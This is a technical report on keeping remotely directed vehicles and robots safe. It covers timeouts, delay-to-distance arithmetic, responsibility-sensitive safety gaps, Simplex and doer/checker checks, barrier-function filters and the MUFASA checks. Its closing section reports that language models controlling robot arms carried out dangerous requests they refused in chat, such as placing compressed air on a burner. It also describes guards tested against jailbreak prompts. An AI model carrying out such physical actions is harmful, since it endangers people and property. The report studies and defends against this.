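Published timeouts vary too widely to copy. *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (2018) gives typical values below 30 milliseconds for handheld machine controls, and below 10 for some uses. The motor manufacturer SEW-EURODRIVE, in *Entering safety parameters*, recommends a timeout of at least three times the safety program's cycle time, typically 150 milliseconds or more. In a PROFINET forum post, *Why Should the Watchdog Time (F_WD_Time) Not Be More Than 130%* (2024), PS-cE says the PROFIsafe specification strongly recommends that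 the timeout exceed the sum of the expected delays by no more than 30 per cent. With a larger margin, the specification's formula for the reaction time would not hold.

#### Finding the slowest normal answer

At the highest security level that Beuster and colleagues tested, Wi-Fi 6 had an average delay of 5 milliseconds and a maximum of 77, while private 5G had an average of 31 and a maximum of 59. A 65-millisecond timeout would have expired at least once on Wi-Fi, despite its lower average delay, but never on 5G.

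They conclude that 5G has a "bounded worst-case latency", but their measurements don't establish a bound. Each test covered 10,000 cycles, and a longer test could have found a longer delay. If none of 10,000 independent messages exceeds a limit, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a shuttle that receives five trajectories a second would have an unnecessary timeout every 11 minutes on average. The tests also took place in an office, and a moving vehicle's connection is likely to vary more.

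Engineers can also design a network with an upper limit on delay. Gala and colleagues propose a Wi-Fi network for their indoor robot in which each device transmits only in its own scheduled time slot. Ordinary Wi-Fi devices wait for the channel to become free, and nothing limits how long that takes. The proposal also reserves processor cores on the server for the robot's software, although in tests this alone did not make the software's running time predictable. The limit on delay doesn't cover jamming, so even this kind of network needs a watchdog.

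A timeout that is too short causes nuisance interventions. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International warns that, besides their direct dangers, these may tempt production staff to manipulate or remove safety functions. If the timeout is too long, the machine keeps following an old instruction.

### Turning delay into distance

The extra distance is the speed multiplied by the delay, so a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.16 metres in an extra 100 milliseconds. Factory engineers use the same calculation to decide how far from a press to mount a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when a hand interrupts one. They assume that a hand moves at up to 2 metres per second. *Measurements of the Safety Function Response Time* (2024) reports an earlier test by the Hamburg group behind the Wi-Fi and 5G measurements. More than 99 per cent of responses took under 99 milliseconds,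 but the slowest took 113.5. A hand would move about 20 centimetres in 99 milliseconds and 23 in 113.5, so a light curtain placed for the shorter time would be 3 centimetres too close.

Delay adds much more distance at road speeds. At 50 km/h, an extra 0.131 seconds adds about 1.8 metres. For remote driving, *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) measured an average delay of 202 milliseconds between a scene and its picture on the operator's screen. A vehicle at 30 km/h travels 1.7 metres in that time, before the operator begins to react. The study concludes that the system could be safe below 20 km/h.

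No practical timeout can ensure that the shuttle's path is still clear when the remote assistant replies. If the assistant takes eight seconds (an illustrative figure) to study a picture and reply, a pedestrian could have walked almost 13 metres since the shuttle took the picture. An expiry time short enough to rule this out would reject nearly every answer, so the low passing speed and the shuttle's own sensors have to protect anyone who has just walked into its path.

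Besides adding distance, delay can make driving performance collapse once it passes a threshold. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) added delays to neural networks driving a simulated car. With up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, the car completed at least 91 per cent of its routes. Performance began to collapse at around 150 milliseconds. At 200 milliseconds, the car completed at most 8 per cent of its routes and had collisions on at least 83 per cent. Other driving software may have a different threshold, but designers should test for one instead of assuming that risk rises in proportion to delay.

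#### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a more complete way to calculate a safe distance using response time. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that each rule pairs a condition the car can check immediately with a response that avoids a collision if the condition holds when the response begins.

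For a car following another in the same lane, the condition is a minimum gap. The rule assumes that the car ahead suddenly brakes hard while the car behind takes some time to respond and may even accelerate meanwhile. The minimum gap is

v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B,

or zero if the result is negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind, v₂ the speed of the car ahead and t the response time. The car behind accelerates by at most a during the response time and then brakes by at least b. The car ahead brakes by at most B.

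The first two terms give the distance that the car behind covers before it starts braking. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it may have reached. The last is the braking distance of the car ahead, which is subtracted because that car also moves forward as it stops.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. Hasuo gives example values of 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for a, b and B. With a response time of 0.450 seconds, the minimum gap is

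6.25 + 0.20 + 27.34 − 12.06 ≈ 21.7 metres.

With a response time of 0.319 seconds, the distance is 18.9 metres, so the extra 0.131 seconds adds 2.9 metres. At constant speed it would add only 1.8 metres, but the car may accelerate for longer and then has to brake from a higher speed. The shuttle brakes at only 3 metres per second squared, so it would need 27.6 metres with the shorter response time and 30.8 metres with the longer one.

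This gap provably prevents the car behind from hitting the one ahead, but only if the assumptions hold. If the car ahead brakes harder than B, a collision is possible. A designer can choose a very large B, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that an infinite B would mean treating every car ahead as if it were standing still, which would bring normal traffic to a halt. They argue that regulators should set reasonable values.

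### Using the gap to decide where to plan

To decide when a car may plan remotely, Dehler and colleagues at Ulm University add a "guarded" state between RSS's usual "safe" and "dangerous" ones. The car repeatedly goes through the following steps:

1. While it is planning on board, it checks its distance from every other vehicle using the on-board response time. If any distance is too small, it carries out the RSS response, such as braking. Otherwise it may switch to the remote planner.
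2. While it is planning remotely, it checks the distances using the remote response time. If all are large enough, the state is safe and nothing changes.
3. If a distance is too small, the car checks it again using the on-board response time plus the time needed to switch back. If it passes this second check, the state is guarded. The car keeps the remote planner but prepares its own.
4. If the distance fails both checks, the state is dangerous. The car switches to its own planner and carries out the RSS response.

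The full method also covers oncoming vehicles and sideways distances. A situation counts as dangerous only if both the lengthwise and the sideways distance are too small.

The researchers measured response times by making an object appear in front of a simulated car and timing its reaction in 500 runs. They used the 99th percentile, meaning that 99 per cent of runs stayed within 0.319 seconds for on-board planning and 0.450 seconds for remote planning. The edge server was also simulated, so the remote-planning figure doesn't include the delays of a real 5G connection.

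#### Warm standby

In the guarded state, the on-board planner is on warm standby, running at a reduced rate with its settings already adjusted for the RSS response. It only has to speed up to take over. This reduced the average switching time from 95.76 to 53.69 milliseconds.

The table applies the formula to these times, with both cars at 50 km/h and the same example values as before.

| What the car has to do | Response time | Minimum gap |
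|---|---|---|
| Respond with its own planner | 0.319 s | 18.9 m |
| Switch back from warm standby, then respond | 0.373 s | 20.0 m |
| Switch back without preparation, then respond | 0.415 s | 21.0 m |
| Respond with the remote planner | 0.450 s | 21.7 m |

With warm standby, the guarded state covers gaps from 20.0 to 21.7 metres. The car would otherwise have to switch back at 21.0 metres, so saving 42 milliseconds lets it keep using the remote planner for almost another metre.

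A designer who copies this method should change two details. Step 1 uses only the on-board response time, so a car with a gap of 19.5 metres could switch to the remote planner and then have to switch back immediately. Using the remote response time for this check as well would prevent that. The method also uses 99th percentiles for the response times but only an average, taken over 30 activations of the rules, for the switching time. About half of all switches may take longer than that average, so the calculation needs a high percentile or an upper limit for the switching time too.

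#### The simulations and road tests

The researchers simulated four two-lane scenarios and two junctions, running each ten times with three methods. The first allowed remote planning wherever the service was available, the second also checked the content of the server's answers, and the third used the RSS extension. The RSS method usually allowed the least remote planning, especially at junctions, but it also greatly reduced the time the car spent planning remotely in situations that are dangerous by RSS's definition. On average, the guarded state lasted 15.5 time steps before the situation became dangerous, which was enough time to prepare the on-board planner.

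This is good evidence that the software follows its rules, but weaker evidence that it reduces crashes, because the study measured danger with the same RSS rules that only this method enforces. Comparing collisions or near misses would be more convincing.

The group then made eight test drives in Ulm with a real 5G connection, while a second vehicle deliberately created dangerous situations. On one drive, ordinary traffic changed the state to guarded after about 24 seconds, and the state became dangerous about six seconds later. The car immediately switched to its own planner and returned to remote planning after another 5.5 seconds.

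Across the eight drives, the state went from safe to guarded and back to safe seven times, and each time the guarded state avoided an unnecessary switch. Six times it went from safe through guarded to dangerous, so the on-board planner was ready to take over. Four times it went directly from safe to dangerous, with no time to prepare. These four of the ten switches happened without warm standby, so the calculation should use the longer switching time for them.

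The road tests don't show what distances a real car needs, because Dehler and colleagues added an artificial 0.3 seconds to both response times to make critical situations easier to create. They also added an allowance for the real sensors. This gave response times of 0.789 seconds on board and 0.87 seconds remotely. The difference between the two fell from 0.131 to 0.081 seconds, although they write that it stayed the same. If switching back from warm standby took 54 milliseconds, as in the simulations, the guarded state covered a range of response times only about a third as wide as it would have with the original difference. This may help explain the four direct changes from safe to dangerous.

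### Is a 99th-percentile response time enough?

Dehler and colleagues argue that the 99th percentile is sufficient for a system that plans ten times a second. On average, one cycle every ten seconds will take too long, but the next starts only 0.1 seconds later and will very probably be fast enough.

Even if this is right, the car needs a larger gap than calculated. When a fast cycle follows a slow one, the car may respond after 0.55 seconds instead of 0.45. With the same example values, that raises the minimum gap from 21.7 to 24.0 metres.

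The argument also assumes that slow cycles don't cluster. If each cycle has an independent 1 per cent chance of being slow, five slow cycles in a row happen about once in 32 years of continuous driving. If a slow cycle instead has a 50 per cent chance (an illustrative figure) of being followed by another, five in a row happen about every five minutes, even though the overall share of slow cycles can still be 1 per cent and the 99th percentile is the same. The Ulm measurements can't show whether slow cycles cluster, because each of the 500 runs recorded only one response.

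Delays are likely to come in clusters. In a test with a real vehicle, *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) found that several handovers between radio cells in a short time caused much worse delays than a single handover. In cloud services, one overloaded service can slow a large system dramatically, and delays can vary by hundreds of times the typical response time, according to *A Survey of Timing Variability in Microservice-Based Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026).

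In the Ulm design, the car itself monitors the gap and can take over without waiting for the server, which makes slow connections less dangerous. The more serious risk is that the on-board planner responds slowly just after it takes over. Dehler and colleagues note that dense traffic increases delays, so slow cycles may be most common when other vehicles are closest. A percentile calculated over all driving conditions would hide this.

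Choosing a higher percentile helps only partly. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a benchmark for in-car AI hardware, uses the 99.9th percentile for safety-critical tasks. This is a compromise, because estimating rarer delays would take longer than the roughly one day that a test now needs. At ten cycles a second, the 99.9th percentile still allows a slow cycle every 100 seconds on average. *FALCON* (2026), a design for camera-processing hardware, argues that a safety case needs an upper limit on the processing time for every frame, and that engineers can measure delays on ordinary graphics processors but can't guarantee such a limit. FALCON fixes the number of processing steps and leaves rare delays elsewhere in the computer to a watchdog.

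The shuttle's designers should therefore record response times continuously in the heaviest traffic on the route and measure the longest run of slow cycles as well as the 99th percentile. The minimum gap should allow for that run. The on-board planner also needs its own watchdog, which can apply the brakes and runs on separate hardware, so that a single overloaded computer can't delay both the planner and the watchdog.

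## Checking whether the content of a message is safe

A trajectory can pass every timing check and still run through a parked van. Because the shuttle has delegated planning, it can't plan the right trajectory itself and compare the two. The content check therefore has to test for something simpler than whether the trajectory is correct.

### Testing for safety instead of correctness

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a computer that sorts lists. It has a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify and a slow one that engineers have proved correct. A small verified component lets the fast program reorder the list but not add, delete or change any item. The component then reads the result once to check that it is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the computer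 always delivers a correctly sorted list, however bad the fast program is.

Driving commands are harder to check, because there is often no quick way to test whether a command is the right one. Sha's solution tests only whether the machine could still recover after carrying out the command. The machine rejects any command that might leave it unable to recover and accepts the rest. The shuttle might therefore accept a slow or uncomfortable trajectory, but not one that leaves it unable to stop in time.

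### The Simplex architecture

Simplex pairs a complex controller that isn't fully verified with a simple, fully verified safety controller. A decision module chooses which one controls the machine. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. For the shuttle, the complex controller is the edge server, and the safety controller could be a short on-board program that brakes while keeping the shuttle in its lane.

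The decision module distinguishes between admissible and recoverable states. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit at that moment. It is recoverable if the safety controller can take over and keep the machine admissible from then on (*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives the formal definition). Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary obstacle 25 metres ahead. Its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but it is not recoverable because the shuttle needs 32 metres to stop. A module that intervened only after a limit was broken would therefore act too late.

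In each control cycle, the module goes through these steps:

1. It receives the server's next command.
2. It works out whether the shuttle could leave the recoverable states before the next cycle.
3. If not, the shuttle carries out the command. Otherwise the safety controller takes over.
4. While the safety controller is in charge, the module checks whether the shuttle is far enough inside the recoverable states to return control to the server.

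A common method for step 2, described in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is to shrink the recoverable set by the furthest that the machine's state can move in one cycle. Suppose, for illustration, that the shuttle's cycle lasts 0.1 seconds and the worst command is to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. In one cycle the shuttle would cover 1.4 metres and its stopping distance would grow from 32.2 to 33.1 metres, so the module must switch at a gap of 34.5 metres. If the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to respond, it must switch at 37.3 metres.

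The gap required to return control must be larger than the gap that triggers taking it away, or control of the shuttle could switch back and forth several times a second. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a design that returns control only when the system is safe and stable.

Boeing's 777 airliner uses the same principle. According to Sha, the 777's normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses the simpler control laws of the 747, which by then had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

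#### What the designers have to prove

The designers have to prove that the safety controller can recover from every state they call recoverable. For the shuttle, they have to show that the brakes can slow it at 3 metres per second squared on every slope and surface of the route, in any weather in which it runs. If there is other traffic, they also have to decide what to assume other road users might do. One option is to use the assumptions behind the minimum gaps in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

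Designers also have to protect the safety controller from the complex one. Sha requires that faults in the unverified software can't corrupt the safety controller or stop it from running on time. A remote server makes part of this easier because it doesn't share a processor with the shuttle's safety controller, but the on-board software that receives the server's messages might share one.

Some controllers work well but are too difficult to verify in advance, even as backups. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the advance proof with checks while the machine runs. In such designs, the machine keeps the most recent plan that passed the check and can return to it at any time. The shuttle could require every trajectory to end at a standstill. If a new trajectory failed the check, the shuttle would follow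 the last one that passed until it stopped.

This removes the need for a verified safety controller, but the check must now verify a complete plan within one cycle. The stored plan is also only as safe as the predictions it relies on. If a pedestrian steps out after the check in a way it did not allow for, the stored plan may lead straight to them.

### The doer/checker pair

In a doer/checker pair, the doer proposes an action and the checker accepts or rejects it. Simplex is a doer/checker pair with a particular kind of checker and a ready replacement for the doer. Doer/checker pairs are attractive because only the checker and whatever acts after a rejection have to meet the strict standards for safety software.

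Designers can lose this advantage without noticing if they let the doer override the checker. *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* (2019), an excerpt from a conference paper by Koopman, Kane and Black, warns against this. A simple checker usually leaves wide margins, so it might keep a vehicle out of an alley that is only slightly wider than the vehicle. If the more capable doer can override the checker by sending a message that the alley is safe, a faulty doer can send the same message, so designers would have to build the doer to the checker's standard. Reducing needless rejections instead requires a more complex checker and more work to verify it.

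The excerpt suggests testing for such dependencies by assuming that the doer knows the full design and is trying to cause harm in the worst possible way, then asking whether it could succeed. The upper limit that the backstop's miss rate, q, places on system failure depends on the same assumption.

For the shuttle, the test assumes that an intruder controls the edge server. If the on-board check takes its list of objects from the server, the intruder can delete a pedestrian from both the list and the plan. If the server can mark objects as harmless litter, the intruder can mark a pedestrian that way. If the check covers collisions but not speed limits, the server remains safety-critical for speed, even if the safety documents classify it differently.

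#### Letting the delegate supply evidence

A checker can stay small even when the doer's job is hard if the doer has to supply evidence that its actions are safe. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) propose an architecture of this kind for automated cars, called certified control. The main controller presents each action along with the evidence, and a small run-time monitor checks only the evidence. The monitor, the sensors and the low-level controls together ensure safety.

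The edge server could, for example, return a selection of the shuttle's own laser readings that show bare road along the planned path. The shuttle would confirm that the readings are genuine and recent and leave no gap wide enough to hide a person. As with sorting, finding the answer takes much more work than checking it. The shuttle might still reject safe paths when rain or a dip in the road leaves it with too few laser readings.

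### Safety filters

A checker accepts or rejects a command, whereas a safety filter changes it as little as possible to make it safe. Most filters use a control barrier function. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed the approach for cars and demonstrated it on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

A barrier function, h, measures how much safety margin the machine has left. It is positive when there is margin to spare, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

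rate of change of h ≥ −α × h,

where α is a positive constant. (The general form allows other functions of h.) The margin may shrink quickly while it is large but only slowly when it is small, and at zero it may not shrink at all. If the machine starts with a positive margin and always satisfies the condition, the margin never becomes negative.

Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the original. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) formulates this as minimising half the squared difference between the two commands, a type of problem that computers solve quickly.

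#### A braking example

Suppose again that the shuttle is approaching a stationary obstacle. Let d be the gap, v the speed, u the commanded acceleration and b the braking that the shuttle can rely on. A suitable barrier function is the gap minus the stopping distance:

h = d − v² / 2b.

The gap shrinks at speed v, and the stopping distance grows at vu / b. Putting these into the condition and solving for u gives

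u ≤ αbh / v − b.

If the server's command is below this limit, the shuttle carries it out unchanged. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the limit. The table gives the results for five separate situations in which the server commands a constant 50 km/h, b is 3 metres per second squared and α is 1 per second. These figures are illustrative.

| Gap to obstacle | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed | What the shuttle does |
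|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 27.9 m | +3.0 m/s² | Holds its speed |
| 50 m | 17.9 m | +0.9 m/s² | Holds its speed |
| 40 m | 7.9 m | −1.3 m/s² | Brakes gently |
| 35 m | 2.9 m | −2.4 m/s² | Brakes firmly |
| 32.2 m | 0 m | −3.0 m/s² | Brakes as hard as it can |

The filter starts braking at 46 metres, well before the Simplex module would switch, but it brakes gently at first. If the designer set α to 0.5, braking would start at 60 metres, and if they set it to 2, braking would start at 39 metres and be harder.

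At zero margin, the limit equals the braking the shuttle can rely on, so its brakes can always satisfy the condition. This depends on b being right. If a wet road reduces the available braking to 2 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs 48 metres to stop. At a gap of 40 metres, the filter would still command only gentle braking. Even if the shuttle braked as hard as it could from there, it would hit the obstacle at about 21 km/h.

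When a safety filter enforces several conditions at once, there may be no command that satisfies all of them. For example, an obstacle ahead may require hard braking while a lorry close behind makes it dangerous. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate in advance where a safe command exists within the limits of the actuators, such as brakes and motors. The method covers machines that linear equations can describe. For other machines, the designer at least needs to specify what happens when the filter finds no safe command.

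A filter can also hide a failing delegate. If the server begins to send slightly dangerous trajectories, the filter corrects them, and passengers notice nothing until the server sends one that the filter can't correct. The shuttle should therefore record every correction and stop using the server if corrections become frequent or large.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Response to an unsafe command | What it must know | What the designers must prove |
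|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The safety controller takes over | The machine's state and which states are recoverable | The safety controller can recover from all those states, and the switch comes in time |
| Black-Box Simplex | The machine continues with the last plan that passed | The full plan and how the surroundings may change | The check never passes an unsafe plan |
| Doer/checker | The machine rejects the command and starts its fallback | A rule that separates safe from unsafe commands | The rule covers every hazard assigned to it, and the doer can't override it |
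| Safety filter | The machine carries out the nearest safe command | How each command changes the safety margin | A safe command always exists within the limits of the brakes and steering |

A machine can use more than one of these. The shuttle could check each new trajectory as a whole and also filter every acceleration command on its way to the motor. The filter would then catch errors that arise on board after the check.

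The proofs all assume that the distance to the obstacle is known, so they don't cover a pedestrian the shuttle's detector misses. Running two copies of the same detector helps little if they share a design fault. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception and recommends combining different algorithms or types of sensor.

### MUFASA: checking remote tracks and trajectories

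The Ulm group's multi-staged framework, MUFASA, is a doer/checker design for a car that can delegate three functions: tracking nearby objects, modelling its surroundings and planning its trajectory. The car's own computer always issues the steering and acceleration commands. All three functions are subject to the timing limits that the group had set for trajectories, which are a delay of at most 50 milliseconds and a gap of at most 100 milliseconds between messages.

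If the data arrives on time, up to five stages check its content. Which stages run depends on what the car has delegated and on the results of earlier stages. The last two columns come from four simulations in which Dehler and colleagues repeatedly corrupted the remote data.

| Stage | What it checks | Times run | Problems found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tracks | Objects that the server reports within the car's sensor range match the car's own detections, to within 0.2 m on average | 1,386 | 24 |
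| 2. Trajectory against map | Any point more than 0.3 m from the reference path is still inside the road boundaries | 582 | 3 |
| 3. Trajectory against tracks | The car's outline never overlaps that of a tracked object | 216 | 15 |
| 4. Trajectory against detections | The same, using the car's unprocessed detections | 76 | 1 |
| 5. Trajectory against grid | The car stays out of occupied cells in a grid map, typically built from laser or radar measurements | 188 | 0 |

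Stage 3 assumes that every object keeps its current speed, and checks the distance the car will cover in 1.8 seconds, which is 25 metres at 50 km/h. Stages 4 and 5 don't have the objects' speeds, so they treat every object as stationary. They normally check only the car's emergency braking distance, which is 12 metres at 50 km/h with braking of 8 metres per second squared. If there is a vehicle ahead, stage 4 requires a larger gap.

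These distances would not be safe for every vehicle. The shuttle needs 32 metres to stop, so a check that looked 25 metres ahead would find a stationary obstacle too late. Even for the Ulm car, 12 metres is tight because it excludes the distance travelled while the system responds. With the group's own response time of 0.319 seconds for on-board planning, the car would travel another 4.4 metres before it began to brake. Stages 4 and 5 also assume that obstacles are stationary, so they can't predict that a cyclist approaching from the side will enter the car's path.

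#### How well it worked

Dehler and colleagues tested three kinds of corrupted data in ten simulated scenarios each. They gave the remote planner the wrong map, emptied its list of objects, or added objects that did not exist. They counted a scenario as a failure if the car crashed or did not reach its destination in time. Without the content checks, the wrong map led the car off its road, and with empty lists it mostly failed to stop behind a vehicle ahead. With the checks, the car stopped using the remote services before anything went wrong.

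In the four simulations behind the table, the attacks came at random and none succeeded. The counts don't measure what share of corrupted messages each stage caught, because most runs may have involved sound data and later stages received only what earlier ones had passed. The grid stage may therefore still be useful despite its count of zero, and Dehler and colleagues leave open whether the car needs it.

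The attacks were also fairly crude. An intruder who knew the checks could plan a trajectory that stays on the road and misses every object by a few centimetres, or one that is safe only if a moving cyclist stands still. Nobody has yet reported how MUFASA performs against such an attacker, which a worst-case bound would have to cover.

#### Why it can't look for missing objects

MUFASA can't check the server's list for missing objects, because the car would have to do its own tracking to tell a missing object from sensor noise. It finds a missing object only if the planned path runs into it, as with a stopped lorry in the lane. If the list omits a child on the pavement who is about to run into the road, the path is clear until the child enters it, whereas a planner that knew about the child would have slowed down earlier. MUFASA also misses objects that only the roadside sensors can detect,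 which are the main reason to delegate tracking at such a junction.

#### The cost in processing and lost service

The checks need very little computing power. The software that manages delegation used 2.3 per cent of one processor core with MUFASA and 2.13 per cent without it. Onboard planning used about 19 per cent of a core.

The checks also made the car delegate less, which was the larger drawback. In a run of almost ten minutes, it used the remote planner for 105 seconds without the checks but only 55 seconds with them. Remote tracking fell from 53 to 42 seconds. Each time a check fails, the car must wait ten seconds before it can delegate again, so five failed checks would be enough to explain the 50-second drop in remote planning.

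Dehler and colleagues describe no attacks in this part of the evaluation, so some of the rejections may have been nuisance interventions, although the remote services could also have made errors without being attacked. For real cars, Dehler and colleagues recommend an even longer wait, which would make each unnecessary rejection more disruptive.

#### The assumption behind the fallback

When a check fails, the car returns to its own software for everything. Dehler and colleagues consider this the safest choice because the on-board functions have to be able to handle every driving situation anyway. But they argue for delegation on the premise that cars can't efficiently handle every situation with their own hardware. Both can be true if the on-board software is slower or more cautious but still safe, which the designer has to show.

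At a blind junction, a car that rejects the remote tracks also loses the roadside sensors' view of the cross traffic. Its own tracker has just restarted and may need a moment to estimate how fast nearby objects are moving. The group plans to investigate stopping safely as an alternative.

### Robots that large AI models direct

A robot may also delegate to a large AI model of the kind behind chatbots, usually running in a provider's data centre. The model receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the coaster", and returns the robot's movements. Geometric checks can stop the arm from hitting the table, but they can't determine whether a particular object should go in a particular place.

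#### The model's own refusals

A model that refuses dangerous requests in chat may not refuse them when it controls a robot. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, tested seven leading models on five dangerous tasks, including putting a can of compressed air on a burner and a lithium battery pack in water. The models refused 73 per cent of the requests in text but only 18 to 25 per cent when they controlled a simulated robot.

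Six of the models then controlled a real two-armed robot. They refused in 18 per cent of 612 trials in which they specified positions for the grippers, and three of them refused in 41 per cent of 252 trials in which they specified joint angles. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused no requests on the real robot, although it had refused every request in text.

Some models didn't recognise the object, while others recognised it but missed the consequences. Models went ahead with the burner task in 174 runs and never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models cite these dangers in text. Only 12 of 214 refusals came after the robot had started the task, so the models seem to look for danger at the beginning and rarely afterwards.

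The study used only one wording for each task, so the exact rates may not hold for other requests. Sun and colleagues also note that models may refuse more often when they suspect a test. Even so, a designer can't treat a model's good behaviour in conversation as a safeguard for the robot.

#### Guards that judge meaning

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a two-stage guard for a wheeled robot that follows plans from a language model.

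1. A separate language model reads general rules, such as not harming anyone, along with the robot's current map of places and objects. It turns them into precise constraints, for example that the robot must never go to a particular region. This model never receives the user's instructions, so a malicious user can't talk it round.
2. Ordinary software compares the plan with the constraints. If the plan satisfies them, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the software substitutes behaviour that does.

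The researchers attacked the planner with prompts designed to defeat its safety training. The guard reduced the share of attacks that produced harmful plans from 92.3 per cent to 2.3 per cent. The share was 5.2 per cent when the attacker could also read the guard's internal state. All ten kinds of safe task still succeeded.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage always enforces the constraints it receives. The remaining failures came from the first stage, which sometimes missed a constraint, for instance one that depended on recognising that a hammer can be a weapon. The guard also needs an accurate map of the surroundings.

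RoboGuard's first stage and the planner both used OpenAI's GPT-4o. If GPT-4o fails to identify an object as dangerous, the planner may use the object and the guard may allow it, which is a common-cause failure. This version of the guard also doesn't meet the definition of a backstop, because it depends on a model that runs in the cloud.

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) places three gates between a model and a robot arm. A task gate reviews the instruction, an action gate reviews each proposed movement, and a commit gate pauses the robot just before it opens its gripper or pours. Each gate sends the camera images to a fast AI model, which returns a safety score. If the score is too low, the robot doesn't act.

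| Model directing the arm | Harmful runs in simulation, without gates | Harmful runs in simulation, with gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% |

Each figure comes from 276 runs. The gates added less than 2 per cent to the time per task for the two strongest OpenAI models. On a real robot arm with the gates in place, four models caused no harm, but a fifth, Grok 4.7, caused harm in 5 of its 13 runs. Thirteen runs per model are too few to show that the other four rarely cause harm.

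In simulation, LEASH's task gate blocked only about half of the dangerous instructions. The two strongest OpenAI models, which had read the same safety policy, refused the rest. LEASH therefore relies partly on the delegate's cooperation and would fail the worst-case test for doer/checker pairs. Some of the harm from the weaker models came from unsteady movement. Grok 4.7, for example, hit the table and a camera. A conventional limit on position and force is better suited to preventing such collisions than a judgement about what a message means.

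The gates also involve a trade-off between safety and usefulness. On the real arm, none of the four models that avoided harm completed either of the two tasks that involved moving a knife near a person's hand. Refusing these tasks was safe, but a robot that refuses to hand anyone a tool is of limited use in a workshop.

#### What the developers leave to other controllers

Google DeepMind does not present its Gemini Robotics models as sufficient protection. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) recommends using a reasoning model to judge whether a task is safe, low-level controllers for collision-free movement, balance and force, and safety mechanisms specific to the robot's hardware. The On-Device 2 model runs on the robot itself, where it can still give wrong answers, so the advice isn't only about unreliable networks.

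Google DeepMind's newest reasoning model can stop a robot when someone comes too close. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, calls this a key requirement of the standards for robots that work alongside people. But the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a similar feature of an earlier model as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) tested leading models on physical safety and found that smaller models and those with less time to think usually performed worse, which matters because an emergency stop needs an answer that is both fast and reliable.

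Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, keep the language model out of the running system. It helps engineers turn the text of a safety standard into a formula while they design the robot. Two on-board computers then apply the formula independently, so that one can continue if the other fails. The robot may run only if its distance from the nearest person is at least

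highest closing speed × signal delay + 1.5 × braking distance.

With a closing speed of 2 metres per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds and a braking distance of 0.2 metres (illustrative figures), the robot has to stop if anyone comes within half a metre. The formula is exact, but a neural network measures the distance from camera images, so the chance that the network misses a person still limits the reliability of the whole function.

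### Where geometric limits end

In the LEASH tests, Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water. Geometric limits can't prevent this kind of damage, because the arm could have followed a collision-free path at low speed and with little force and still destroyed the phone. *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, an earlier Google DeepMind report, uses the term "semantic safety" for the many common-sense constraints of working around people. A safety filter has no variable to represent most of these constraints.

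Designers can turn some of these constraints into geometric ones. A robot can keep open cups at least, say, 30 centimetres from anything electrical, if it can recognise both. The shuttle's server might plan a stop on a level crossing, where there is no obstacle until a train comes. An on-board map that marks the crossing as a no-stopping zone would let the shuttle reject that plan. But somebody has to think of each rule in advance, and the machine has to detect whatever the rule refers to.

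A check can also miss purely physical hazards if its sensors don't measure the right thing. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), AI agents improved the instructions for a simulated robot arm, and a gate admitted only facts that a measurement supported. In all seven unsafe test runs, the first contact was at the rear of the gripper's right finger, which sits 12 millimetres lower than the fingertip when the gripper points straight down. The robot's tools reported only the fingertip's position, so the gate could never admit a fact about the rear of the finger.

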